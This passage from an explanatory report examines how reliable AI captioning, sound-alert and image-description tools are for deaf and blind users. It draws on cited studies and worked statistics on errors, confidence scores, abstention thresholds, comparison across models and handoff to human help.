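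The make-up of the group is a bigger problem, because only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users were deaf or hard of hearing. If the other 473 had rated captions as nondisabled people did, with 59% calling them mostly accurate, the figure for the whole group would have been at least 53%, even if none of the 54 had agreed. It was actually 50%, so hearing people with other disabilities must also have given lower ratings than nondisabled people.

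Disabled users may have given lower ratings because their captions were worse. Participants complained that captioning software did poorly with unusual speech and with the synthetic voices that some disabled people use to talk. If disabled people caption such conversations more often, their lower ratings may be correct.

The harm figures don't isolate the effect of deafness either. Hearing people with other disabilities reported harm almost three times as often as nondisabled people, a difference that deafness can't explain. Deaf and hard-of-hearing users also used captions more often, with 54% using them daily compared with 20% of hearing users. By the same rough calculation as for image descriptions, that difference alone would lead about 19% of deaf and hard-of-hearing users to report harm. The observed figure was 24%, but only 13 people reported harm, and the true figure could plausibly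 be from about 14% to 38%.

Some caption errors are also as hard to notice as a misread dose. For example, a sentence with a word missing may still make sense. One participant wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog." Another participant's captions showed the wrong date for a citizenship ceremony.

An experiment with deepfakes, which are videos or recordings that AI has altered or invented, suggests how much people can miss when the evidence is only in the sound. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), participants judged whether clips were real and said how sure they were. When deaf participants felt confident about a clip in which only the sound was fake, they called it real 68% of the time, compared with 4% for confident hearing participants. Caption errors leave more clues because the viewer can read the text.

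### Caption ratings compared with measured errors

Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, measured caption accuracy, which the foundation's survey did not. They recruited 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, and collected 4,832 ratings of caption quality, from 1 to 7, for short clips from live American television. Each clip had either the broadcaster's captions or automatic ones, either in sync with the sound or delayed.

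| | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or added words per 100 spoken | 34 | 17 |
| Average rating, in step with the sound | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Average rating, with a typical delay | 3.7 (about 8 seconds) | 4.8 (2 seconds) |
| Correlation between word errors and ratings | −0.69 | −0.39 |

Ratings reflected accuracy when participants compared clips with the same kind of captions, especially broadcast captions. Automatic captions varied less in accuracy from clip to clip, which weakens any correlation, but correcting for this would bring the correlation for automatic captions only to about −0.5. Automatic captions had half as many errors as broadcast captions but were rated almost the same, so ratings barely reflected the number of errors when the two kinds were compared.

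One reason is that word counts give every error equal weight. The automatic captions often lacked speaker labels and got names and punctuation wrong. When trained assessors included such faults and weighted each by its seriousness, the broadcast captions scored slightly higher.

Another possible reason is that broadcast captions often left out whole stretches of speech, which a viewer without sound may not notice. Hard-of-hearing and hearing participants, who were more likely to have the sound on, leaned more towards the automatic captions than deaf participants did. This could be because they noticed more omissions, but they also minded delays more, and the broadcast captions had longer delays.

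Delay affected ratings more than the choice between the two kinds of captions did. People who call captions only "somewhat accurate" in a survey may therefore be complaining partly about delay.

A technology's reputation can also persist after its quality changes. In the foundation's survey, 67% of disabled caption users said human captions were better than AI ones. Thompson and colleagues ask whether the poor reputation of automatic captions among deaf people still reflects their quality. They couldn't answer this from their own comparison because they didn't know which broadcast captions a human had made.

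### Captions that mark doubtful words

Speech recognition software usually gives each word a confidence score, so captions could warn a deaf reader about the words most likely to be wrong. Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth tested this in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition* (2017), using simulated business meetings with captions that had an error rate of about 23%. They showed 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing people plain captions and three versions that marked uncertain words with italics, underlining or bold yellow text.

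Participants had liked the idea of marked captions, but after trying them, 86% ranked plain captions first. Many found the markings distracting because they already had to divide their attention between the captions and the speaker. They also thought the marked captions were less accurate, although the error rates were identical. These lower estimates may have been more realistic, since some participants said the markings made them more aware of errors, and anyone who had been missing errors would have overestimated the captions' accuracy.

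People may dislike warnings that work. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on a visual task in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance. Preferences also vary. Earlier work cited in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024) found that hard-of-hearing people were more receptive to marked captions than deaf people were. Deaf students who helped design captions for *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) asked for the red squiggly lines they knew from word processors.

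The greater problem is that the scores miss too many errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine speech recognisers on 90 English recordings. Even with the best cut-off for each transcript, the scores missed roughly half of the errors, and about half of the words they flagged were correct. In a transcript with 80 wrong words, a reader would see about 40 of them marked, along with about 40 correct words, and the other 40 errors would look as reliable as the rest of the text. Missing words have no score, so Kuhn and colleagues had to leave them out of this test, and such marking could not have warned the dog's owner.

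Thirty-six hearing people then corrected German transcripts while listening to the recording. They removed 47% of the errors without highlighting, 48% with moderate highlighting and 45% with heavy highlighting. With moderate highlighting, they were more likely to change a highlighted word than an unmarked one, so the markings influenced where they looked without improving the result. Deaf readers might gain more from the markings because they can't listen for the errors, but they would also find it harder to tell which marked words were right.

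### Alerts for sounds

Users of a device that detects household sounds learn far less about its misses than about its false alarms, because they see nothing when it misses a sound. A wrong caption, by contrast, appears on the screen.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 deaf and hard-of-hearing people for *UbiHearo*, and 71% said they missed sounds at home more than once a day. Respondents could count only the sounds they later found out about or assumed they had missed, so the real number could be much higher.

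The same researchers point out that a sound-recognition app can have high average accuracy and still miss the sounds its users care about most, such as a shout in traffic or an alarm while the television is on. Some apps also miss sounds because they listen only part of the time to save battery. An app that listened for one second in every five would pick up a smoke alarm that kept sounding, but it would miss a half-second shout entirely 70% of the time.

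The smartwatch app SoundWatch shows how much test accuracy can differ from what a user observes. Its best model was right 97.6% of the time on the three highest-priority sounds, but participants in a trial with eight deaf and hard-of-hearing people still raised concerns about wrong labels and delays (Jain, Ngo and colleagues, 2020, *SoundWatch*). They wanted the shortest possible delay for urgent sounds such as fire alarms, and the highest possible accuracy for everyday sounds, so that the watch wouldn't disturb them needlessly. This is sensible, since a moment's worry over a false fire alarm is much less serious than a death that a late one could cause.

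In *Not There Yet*, Huang, Chhabria and Jain (2023) later had people use SoundWatch in daily life for three weeks. The app was designed to detect 20 kinds of sound, including door knocks, barking dogs and fire alarms. Three weeks is long enough to judge how well the app detects door knocks, but not fire alarms. If a smoke alarm goes off twice a year, the chance that it goes off during those three weeks is only about one in nine, so most participants would not find out whether the app detects it.

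A deaf user can check a sound-recognition app herself by pressing the test button on her smoke alarm and watching for the alert. Even if the app responds in all 20 tests, it could plausibly still miss one alarm in eight. She would also have to repeat the test with the television on, the bedroom door closed and the phone under a pillow, because a response in a quiet kitchen is poor evidence that the app will wake her at night.

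## Designing devices for users who cannot check the output

Test conditions matter for photographs as much as for sounds. An app that names products correctly in clear photographs may fail on those its owner takes. Its maker has to test it on pictures like hers to give her a useful accuracy figure.

### Accuracy on users' own photographs

Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested how accurately four AI models describe packaged food, toiletries, medicines and household goods. Each model described 1,859 product photographs chosen from VizWiz, a public collection of pictures taken by blind people. Four researchers then judged all 7,436 descriptions by hand, counting a description as right only if it gave the product, brand and variety without serious errors.

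| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Two or more flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The most common flaws were blur, bad framing and rotation. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 25% of all flawed photographs but only 1.5% of flawless ones. Newer models probably do better, but a maker who tested them only on flawless photographs would still overstate their accuracy.

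An average over all users could also mislead, because accuracy depends on the quality of each user's photographs. Judging by GPT-4.1's results, a user would hear a correct description about 94% of the time if four in five of her photographs were flawless, but only about 80% of the time if one in five were. Some people can't do much to improve their photographs. In a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people that Garg and colleagues ran before the test, respondents described physical disabilities that made it hard to hold a camera steady.

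The test may have been easier or harder than everyday use. The researchers made the task easier by leaving out products they could not identify themselves and photographs that most people could not caption. But in everyday use, users often replace a bad photograph before they act on the answer. In the survey, 63% said they typically needed two or three photographs.

The error rates also combine incomplete answers with wrong ones. If an app says only "beans", the user knows that the kind of beans is missing and can try again, but she has no such clue when it confuses tinned pears with tinned peaches. This mix-up happened to a respondent whose husband is very allergic to peaches. Respondents rated missing information as the most frequent problem, ahead of inaccurate descriptions. A maker could therefore state separately how often its app is right, incomplete and wrong.

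Accuracy also has to be measured separately for each task. On flawed photographs, GPT-4.1 did no worse with rounded labels (77%) than with products that had neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text (74%). But a model can often name a product from its large print, while the dose is in small print, so these figures don't show that apps can read pill bottles reliably. Garg and colleagues did not score ingredients or expiry dates, because they could not reliably make them out in the photographs. They cite an earlier study in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages were legible. For most of the others, an app could only guess or decline to answer.

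Video is harder still. *EgoBlind* (Xiao, 2025) tested 16 models on questions about video filmed from a blind person's viewpoint. The best were right nearly 60% of the time, compared with 87.4% for people.

An app could also detect the flaws in a particular photograph and report how often it is right on similar ones. A user who heard "this picture is blurred, and I name about three in four blurred products correctly" would know to check that answer. She would have trouble judging the photograph herself. Even after an app had rejected a photograph, only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew what was wrong with it.

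A user can hear such a figure in a few seconds, but producing it is slow and reduces somebody's privacy, because people have to look at the photographs and establish the right answers. Four researchers in Garg and colleagues' study spent more than three months reviewing and labelling the flawed photographs. Even then, accuracy estimates for small categories remain uncertain. GPT-4.1 named 49 of 55 products correctly when rotation was the only flaw, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 78% to 96%.

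### Practice on known objects and spot checks

A user can find out how well an app works for her by practising on objects whose identity she can check. A sighted friend could attach a braille tag to each of 30 products. She would photograph each one, hear the app's answer, decide whether to believe it, and only then read the tag. This would show her how often the app is right and which products it confuses. Because she decides before reading the tag, she would also learn how many of the app's errors she fails to notice.

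A perfect score would prove less than she might expect. If the app's true error rate is e, its chance of making no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that remains plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

For small error rates, the solution is close to:

e = 3/n

The rule of three uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 trials without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3/30, or 10%, and after 300 it is about 1%. A single error in 30 trials raises the limit to about 15%.

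Nearly half of Garg and colleagues' respondents said it took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted about a product. At that speed, 30 trials would take one to two hours, and 300 would take ten to twenty. The user might have to start again after an update and would need separate trials for medicine bottles.

An afternoon's practice could stop someone from relying on a poor app, because an app that is wrong a quarter of the time has a 94% chance of making at least one error in ten trials. But that much practice could not show that a good app is safe for reading doses.

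Spot checks spread the work of checking over everyday use. The app could save each photograph with its answer and pick one in ten at random for a sighted person to look at later. Someone who uses the app five times a day would get about 15 checks a month. After four months and 60 checks without an error, she could be fairly sure that the error rate was below about 5%. The photographs have to be picked at random so that the checks include answers she doesn't doubt.

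A spot check usually comes too late to prevent harm from the answer it examines, but it can correct an error that the app would otherwise repeat, such as misnaming the same packet every week. The sighted person sees only the photograph, so if the label is out of frame, she can report that the app had nothing to read, but not what the product was. Spot checks also require the user to share a random sample of her photographs, including some she might prefer to keep private.

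Some blind people already try apps on familiar objects, but this doesn't show how much they learn from it. Hong and Kacorri's participants handled the same 15 products twice, and became faster without detectably improving at noticing errors. But that experiment was designed to measure how people handled errors, not to train them, and Garg and colleagues did not test training either. The argument for practice therefore relies on experiments with sighted people, such as one by Li and Steyvers in which participants learned to correct for misleading confidence scores when they saw the right answer after every trial. Blind users might learn more slowly, because each trial would take them minutes instead of seconds.

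### Declining to answer

An app can avoid some errors by declining to answer when its confidence score is below a threshold. The table applies three thresholds to App A, the calibrated app from the earlier comparison of confidence scores. App A gave 40 sharp photographs a score of 95%, 40 slightly blurred ones 80% and 20 badly blurred ones 50%.

| Lowest score at which the app answers | Answers | Wrong answers | Right answers withheld |
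|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 40 | 2 | 42 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% withholds one right answer for each error it prevents. Raising it again to 95% withholds four right answers for each error. That trade-off is reasonable for a medicine but not for a tin of soup, because a mistake about medicine can do more harm, which is also why a user should check the medicine and not the tin. An app with a single threshold will either withhold too many right answers about soup or let through too many errors about medicine.

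The user can take another photograph whenever the app declines. If each new photograph is as likely to be sharp as the last, she will need an average of 1.25 photographs per answer with the 80% threshold and 2.5 with the 95% threshold. If her hands shake or the bottle is shiny, she may need many more, or never get an answer.

Designers of devices that listen for alarms face a similar choice between false alerts and misses. An app might have a sensitivity, d′, of 3, meaning that its average scores for alarms and for other loud sounds are three standard deviations apart. Loosening its threshold might then reduce missed alarms from 16% to 2%, but it would raise the share of other loud sounds that trigger a false alert from 2% to 16%. In a home with 100 other loud sounds a week, false alerts would rise from about 2 a week to about 16.

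Withholding an uncertain result is more dangerous in a sound-recognition app for deaf users than in a label-reading app for blind users. A blind user knows when her app has not named a tin, but a deaf user whose app stays silent will think there was no sound. If the app detects what might be a smoke alarm, it should show an alert such as "possible alarm".

Thresholds work only if the system can recognise when it lacks evidence. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) tested this ability. The researchers first surveyed 106 people about how they used AI. Most used AI tools but raised concerns about complex scenes and missing context. The researchers then built five sets of tests based on the answers and ran them on 13 openly available models.

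The image or video did not contain enough information to answer some questions, so the right response was to say so. Hildebrandt (2026) reports in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* that the models could not reliably distinguish knowledge from guesswork and often answered without any sign of uncertainty.

Instructing a model to decline more often can make it refuse questions it could have answered. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the unanswerable questions but be useless, so a test of abstention must also count unnecessary refusals. Garg and colleagues cite similar research on flawed photographs, in which the best instruction to abstain gave an accuracy of only 78%.

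These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at detecting when they can't answer. But Anders Søgaard, one of the Copenhagen researchers, told Hildebrandt that the hardest questions get the most confident answers, a problem that greater accuracy alone would not solve. If a model's confidence scores follow the same pattern, a threshold will withhold its answers to easy questions and let through its guesses on hard ones.

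Hong and Kacorri's app declined to answer when its confidence was low, but about a quarter of the labels it gave were still wrong. A user who knows that her app can answer "Don't know" may reasonably take any label it gives as more likely to be right, so abstention can increase her trust in the wrong labels too.

Frequent refusals may instead reduce trust. Garg and colleagues cite research which found that people who got delays or no useful response could come to see a system as inaccurate, even when the underlying model was working properly.

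Asking users for a better photograph helps only if they know how to take one. Seeing AI beeps to help the user get an object or barcode into view. Of the survey respondents who described using this feature, 14 were positive and 27 were negative or had mixed feelings. One compared it to "a game of hot and cold". Be My AI comments on the photograph afterwards, and 26 of the 47 people who gave an opinion on this feedback were positive. Others complained that it didn't tell them whether the problem was the light, the angle or the position, and one said "you have to tell someone how to fix it".

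An app can withhold only part of an answer. In Garg and colleagues' test, descriptions that counted as wrong often contained parts that were right. The researchers suggest that a system could keep the high-confidence parts and leave out the rest. For example, it could give the brand of a tin and add that it could not read the variety. The user could then decide whether the missing detail was worth another photograph.

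### Showing where descriptions disagree

To leave out only the doubtful parts, an app has to find them. One method is to generate several descriptions of the same picture and look for contradictions. Many blind users already do this themselves by comparing several apps. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a system that does it for them.

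Their system sent each picture and question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times each. Another model split the nine descriptions into single claims and grouped the claims about the same thing. It then wrote one combined description that included the alternatives, such as a coffee table with "a marble or glass or wood top". It also wrote a short summary of where the models' descriptions agreed, where they conflicted, and which details came from only one model.

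Fifteen people tested the system, nine of them totally blind and six with some light perception. All had used AI descriptions before. The researchers chose nine difficult pictures. Three showed things that models often misread, such as maps and graphs, three were poor photographs, and three raised questions of taste, such as whether a room's decorations went together.

Each participant studied three pictures with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the combined description and summary. They had up to four minutes per picture to say aloud which claims seemed unreliable, meaning wrong, speculative or a matter of opinion. They then rated the reliability of what they had heard.

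| | Single description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average number of flags per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description. Some of those flags were mistaken, but flags on claims that were wrong or speculative also rose about fivefold, from 18 to 91.

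The comparison is still less favourable than it looks, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and probably more errors. If they contained five times as many errors, participants could have flagged five times as many while noticing the same share. Chen and colleagues counted the errors people found but not those they missed, so the experiment doesn't show that people would catch a larger share of the errors in the one description their usual app gives them.

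How people found the errors is better evidence that the method helps. When they had a single description, they most often doubted a claim because of a lack of detail, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. One participant thought a graph's description was very reliable because it had no tentative language and "sounded more factual", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. When people had several descriptions, about 95% of their flags came from inconsistencies between them, which are a much better clue because two incompatible claims can't both be right.

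Participants also lost trust in some correct claims, wrongly flagging 13 with the combined version, compared with 5 with a single description. One participant doubted a correct figure for Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. But models often leave out different details of a complicated picture, so an omission doesn't mean that they disagree. An app could reduce such mistakes by separating details that other models contradict from details they leave out. The summary did this to some extent by listing unique mentions separately from disagreements.

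True flags rose faster than false ones, so the extra doubt was somewhat selective. Among flags on matters of fact, 78% were correct when users had a single description and 88% when they had the combined version. But the 78% figure comes from only 23 flags, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The reliability ratings don't show whether participants trusted the descriptions the right amount. Participants rated everything they had heard as a whole, not right and wrong claims separately, and the researchers did not compare the ratings with the descriptions' actual accuracy. The pictures were also deliberately difficult, so a lower rating may have been correct, but the study doesn't show whether trust would also fall for easy pictures that the models describe well.

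Errors that the models share would be the most dangerous, because nothing would reveal them. If three models each read 80 of 100 labels correctly and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right on about 51 labels, and they would almost never agree on a wrong answer. If five of the labels instead led all three models to the same wrong answer, while their other errors remained unrelated, the models would agree on about 62 labels and be wrong on five of them (8%). This is much better than a single model's 20% error rate, but the user would have the most confidence in the answers the models agreed on, including those five errors.

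Some participants in Chen and colleagues' study found agreement between models reassuring. One said she felt "pretty secure" about claims on which all the models agreed. The study did not test how people respond to errors that the models share. Garg and colleagues found photographs on which all four of their models failed. One showed a box of the cough medicine Mucinex, blurred and turned on its side, with half of the first letter out of frame. Models that fail on the same photograph may give different wrong answers, and that disagreement would still warn the user. But if the photograph cuts off the words "sugar free", every model may describe the ordinary version.

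Running one model three times gives even less protection, since it may misread the picture in the same way each time. This makes the system's percentages easy to misunderstand. In one example, the table top was marble in 56% of the descriptions, glass in 33% and wood in 11%. It was marble in all three GPT-4o descriptions and two of the three from Gemini, and glass in all three from Claude. The 56% is only the share of the nine descriptions that included marble, but a user might take it as the chance that the table was marble. Running one of the models more often would have changed the figure.

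The method also takes more of the user's time and reduces their privacy. Thirteen of the 15 participants said the list of nine was too much to process, because a screen reader reads everything in order and the listener has to remember the differences. The short summary solved much of this problem, and 11 people ranked it first among the ways of presenting descriptions. But a summary still adds to what the user has to hear. Even without one, Be My AI often gave lengthy answers instead of the specific information people needed, according to a University of Maryland study described in *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026). Comparing models from three companies also means sending the photograph to all three.

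Chen and colleagues' participants liked the extra information far more than deaf readers liked captions with marked words, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. Readers of live captions have to keep up with the speaker, while these participants had four minutes per picture and instructions to look for errors. They might be less patient during an everyday task such as finding the soup. When they chose their own pictures to try with the system, 14 of the 18 involved high stakes, such as health information or the path of a tornado. An app could therefore give one description by default and compare several when the user asks.

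### Handing over to a person or a tagged label

If an error could cause serious harm, a more dependable source may be better than more information about an unreliable one. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 53% of respondents leaned towards human help when safety mattered most, but 45% said they would usually or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medicine label, although several apps warn against this. One respondent suspected an error only because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and then called the pharmacy. A general warning on a help page is evidently not enough, so an app might offer to call someone whenever a user asks about a medicine.

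Human help isn't perfect either. People answered only 87.4% of the *EgoBlind* questions correctly, although reading a clearly visible label is much easier than answering questions about a video. The earlier rule for when to check assumed that the check was always right. If the person can also make mistakes, asking is worthwhile only when:

(error rate of the app − error rate of the person) × L > c

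In the medicine example, acting on a wrong answer causes 1,000 units of trouble (L, as before) and asking someone causes 5 (c). If the app misreads 5% of doses and the person the user asks misreads 1%, asking prevents an expected 40 units of trouble and adds 5. If the app misread fewer than 1.5% of doses, asking would add more trouble than it prevented, by this calculation. But a user can't tell from her own experience whether the app is that accurate, because she would need about 200 checked readings without an error.

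A radio tag removes the need for a camera. Some of Garg and colleagues' respondents used ScripTalk, a system in which a pharmacy attaches a tag to the medicine and a device reads the prescription details aloud. Blur, glare and curved bottles can't affect it, and the user doesn't have to call anyone. The information can still be wrong if the pharmacy enters the wrong details or puts the tag on the wrong bottle. The system also works only for medicines that a pharmacy has tagged, so it can't help with a packet of painkillers from the supermarket.

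Concerns about privacy can lead users to prefer either a person or an app. In the survey, 56% would usually use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, often because they would feel embarrassed to discuss private matters with another person. But when the concern was data privacy, 47% leaned towards human help. One respondent pointed out that a person can share information with only a limited number of people, while using AI gives more companies access to it. An app should therefore ask users before sending a picture of a medicine to a volunteer, so that they can make this choice themselves.

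Asking for help can also mean waiting and depending on somebody else's time. The wait is getting shorter now that ordinary-looking sunglasses can call a volunteer (Disability World, 2026), but a faster call doesn't give people the independence that many want from a device. Puri, Annan and colleagues (2026) found similar preferences in *Indoor Navigation Challenges for People With Visual Impairments in a Clinical Setting*. Participants still preferred human help in complex areas, but many were willing to use AI guidance if it was reliable.

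An app also has to recognise a dangerous task before it can suggest help. If it mistakes a medicine for sweets, it won't offer to call anyone. It should therefore react to weak signs, such as the letters "mg" or a question about how many to take, because a missed offer could leave the user with the wrong dose, which is worse than losing a few seconds to an unnecessary one. The app can't detect that someone in the household is allergic to peaches, so users need a way to add their own allergies and medicines to the list.

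### Warnings about immediate hazards

A blind person about to walk into a hole has no time to call a volunteer or compare nine descriptions. She needs a warning that interrupts whatever the device is saying. According to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a news report on a review in the journal *Biomedical Engineering Letters*, major commercial aids lack such warnings and don't indicate how reliable each output is. The review proposes devices that adapt to the user's task.

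Adding these warnings would take more than a new setting. In *VIABench*, a set of tests based on video collected from blind people, models had particular difficulty with reminders they had to give without being asked. To give such a reminder, a model must anticipate what the user will need and respond in time. If a warning takes three seconds, a user walking at a normal speed of about 1.3 metres a second will have gone about four metres before it arrives.

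False alarms are another problem. A device that examined the scene once a second would make 1,200 judgements on a 20-minute walk. If it mistook a safe scene for a dangerous one only 0.5% of the time, it would still interrupt a blind user about six times per walk for no reason. To limit false warnings to one every ten walks, it could make no more than one such mistake in 12,000 judgements. A stricter threshold would reduce the interruptions, but the device would miss more real hazards, and the user would still need a cane or guide dog to find them.
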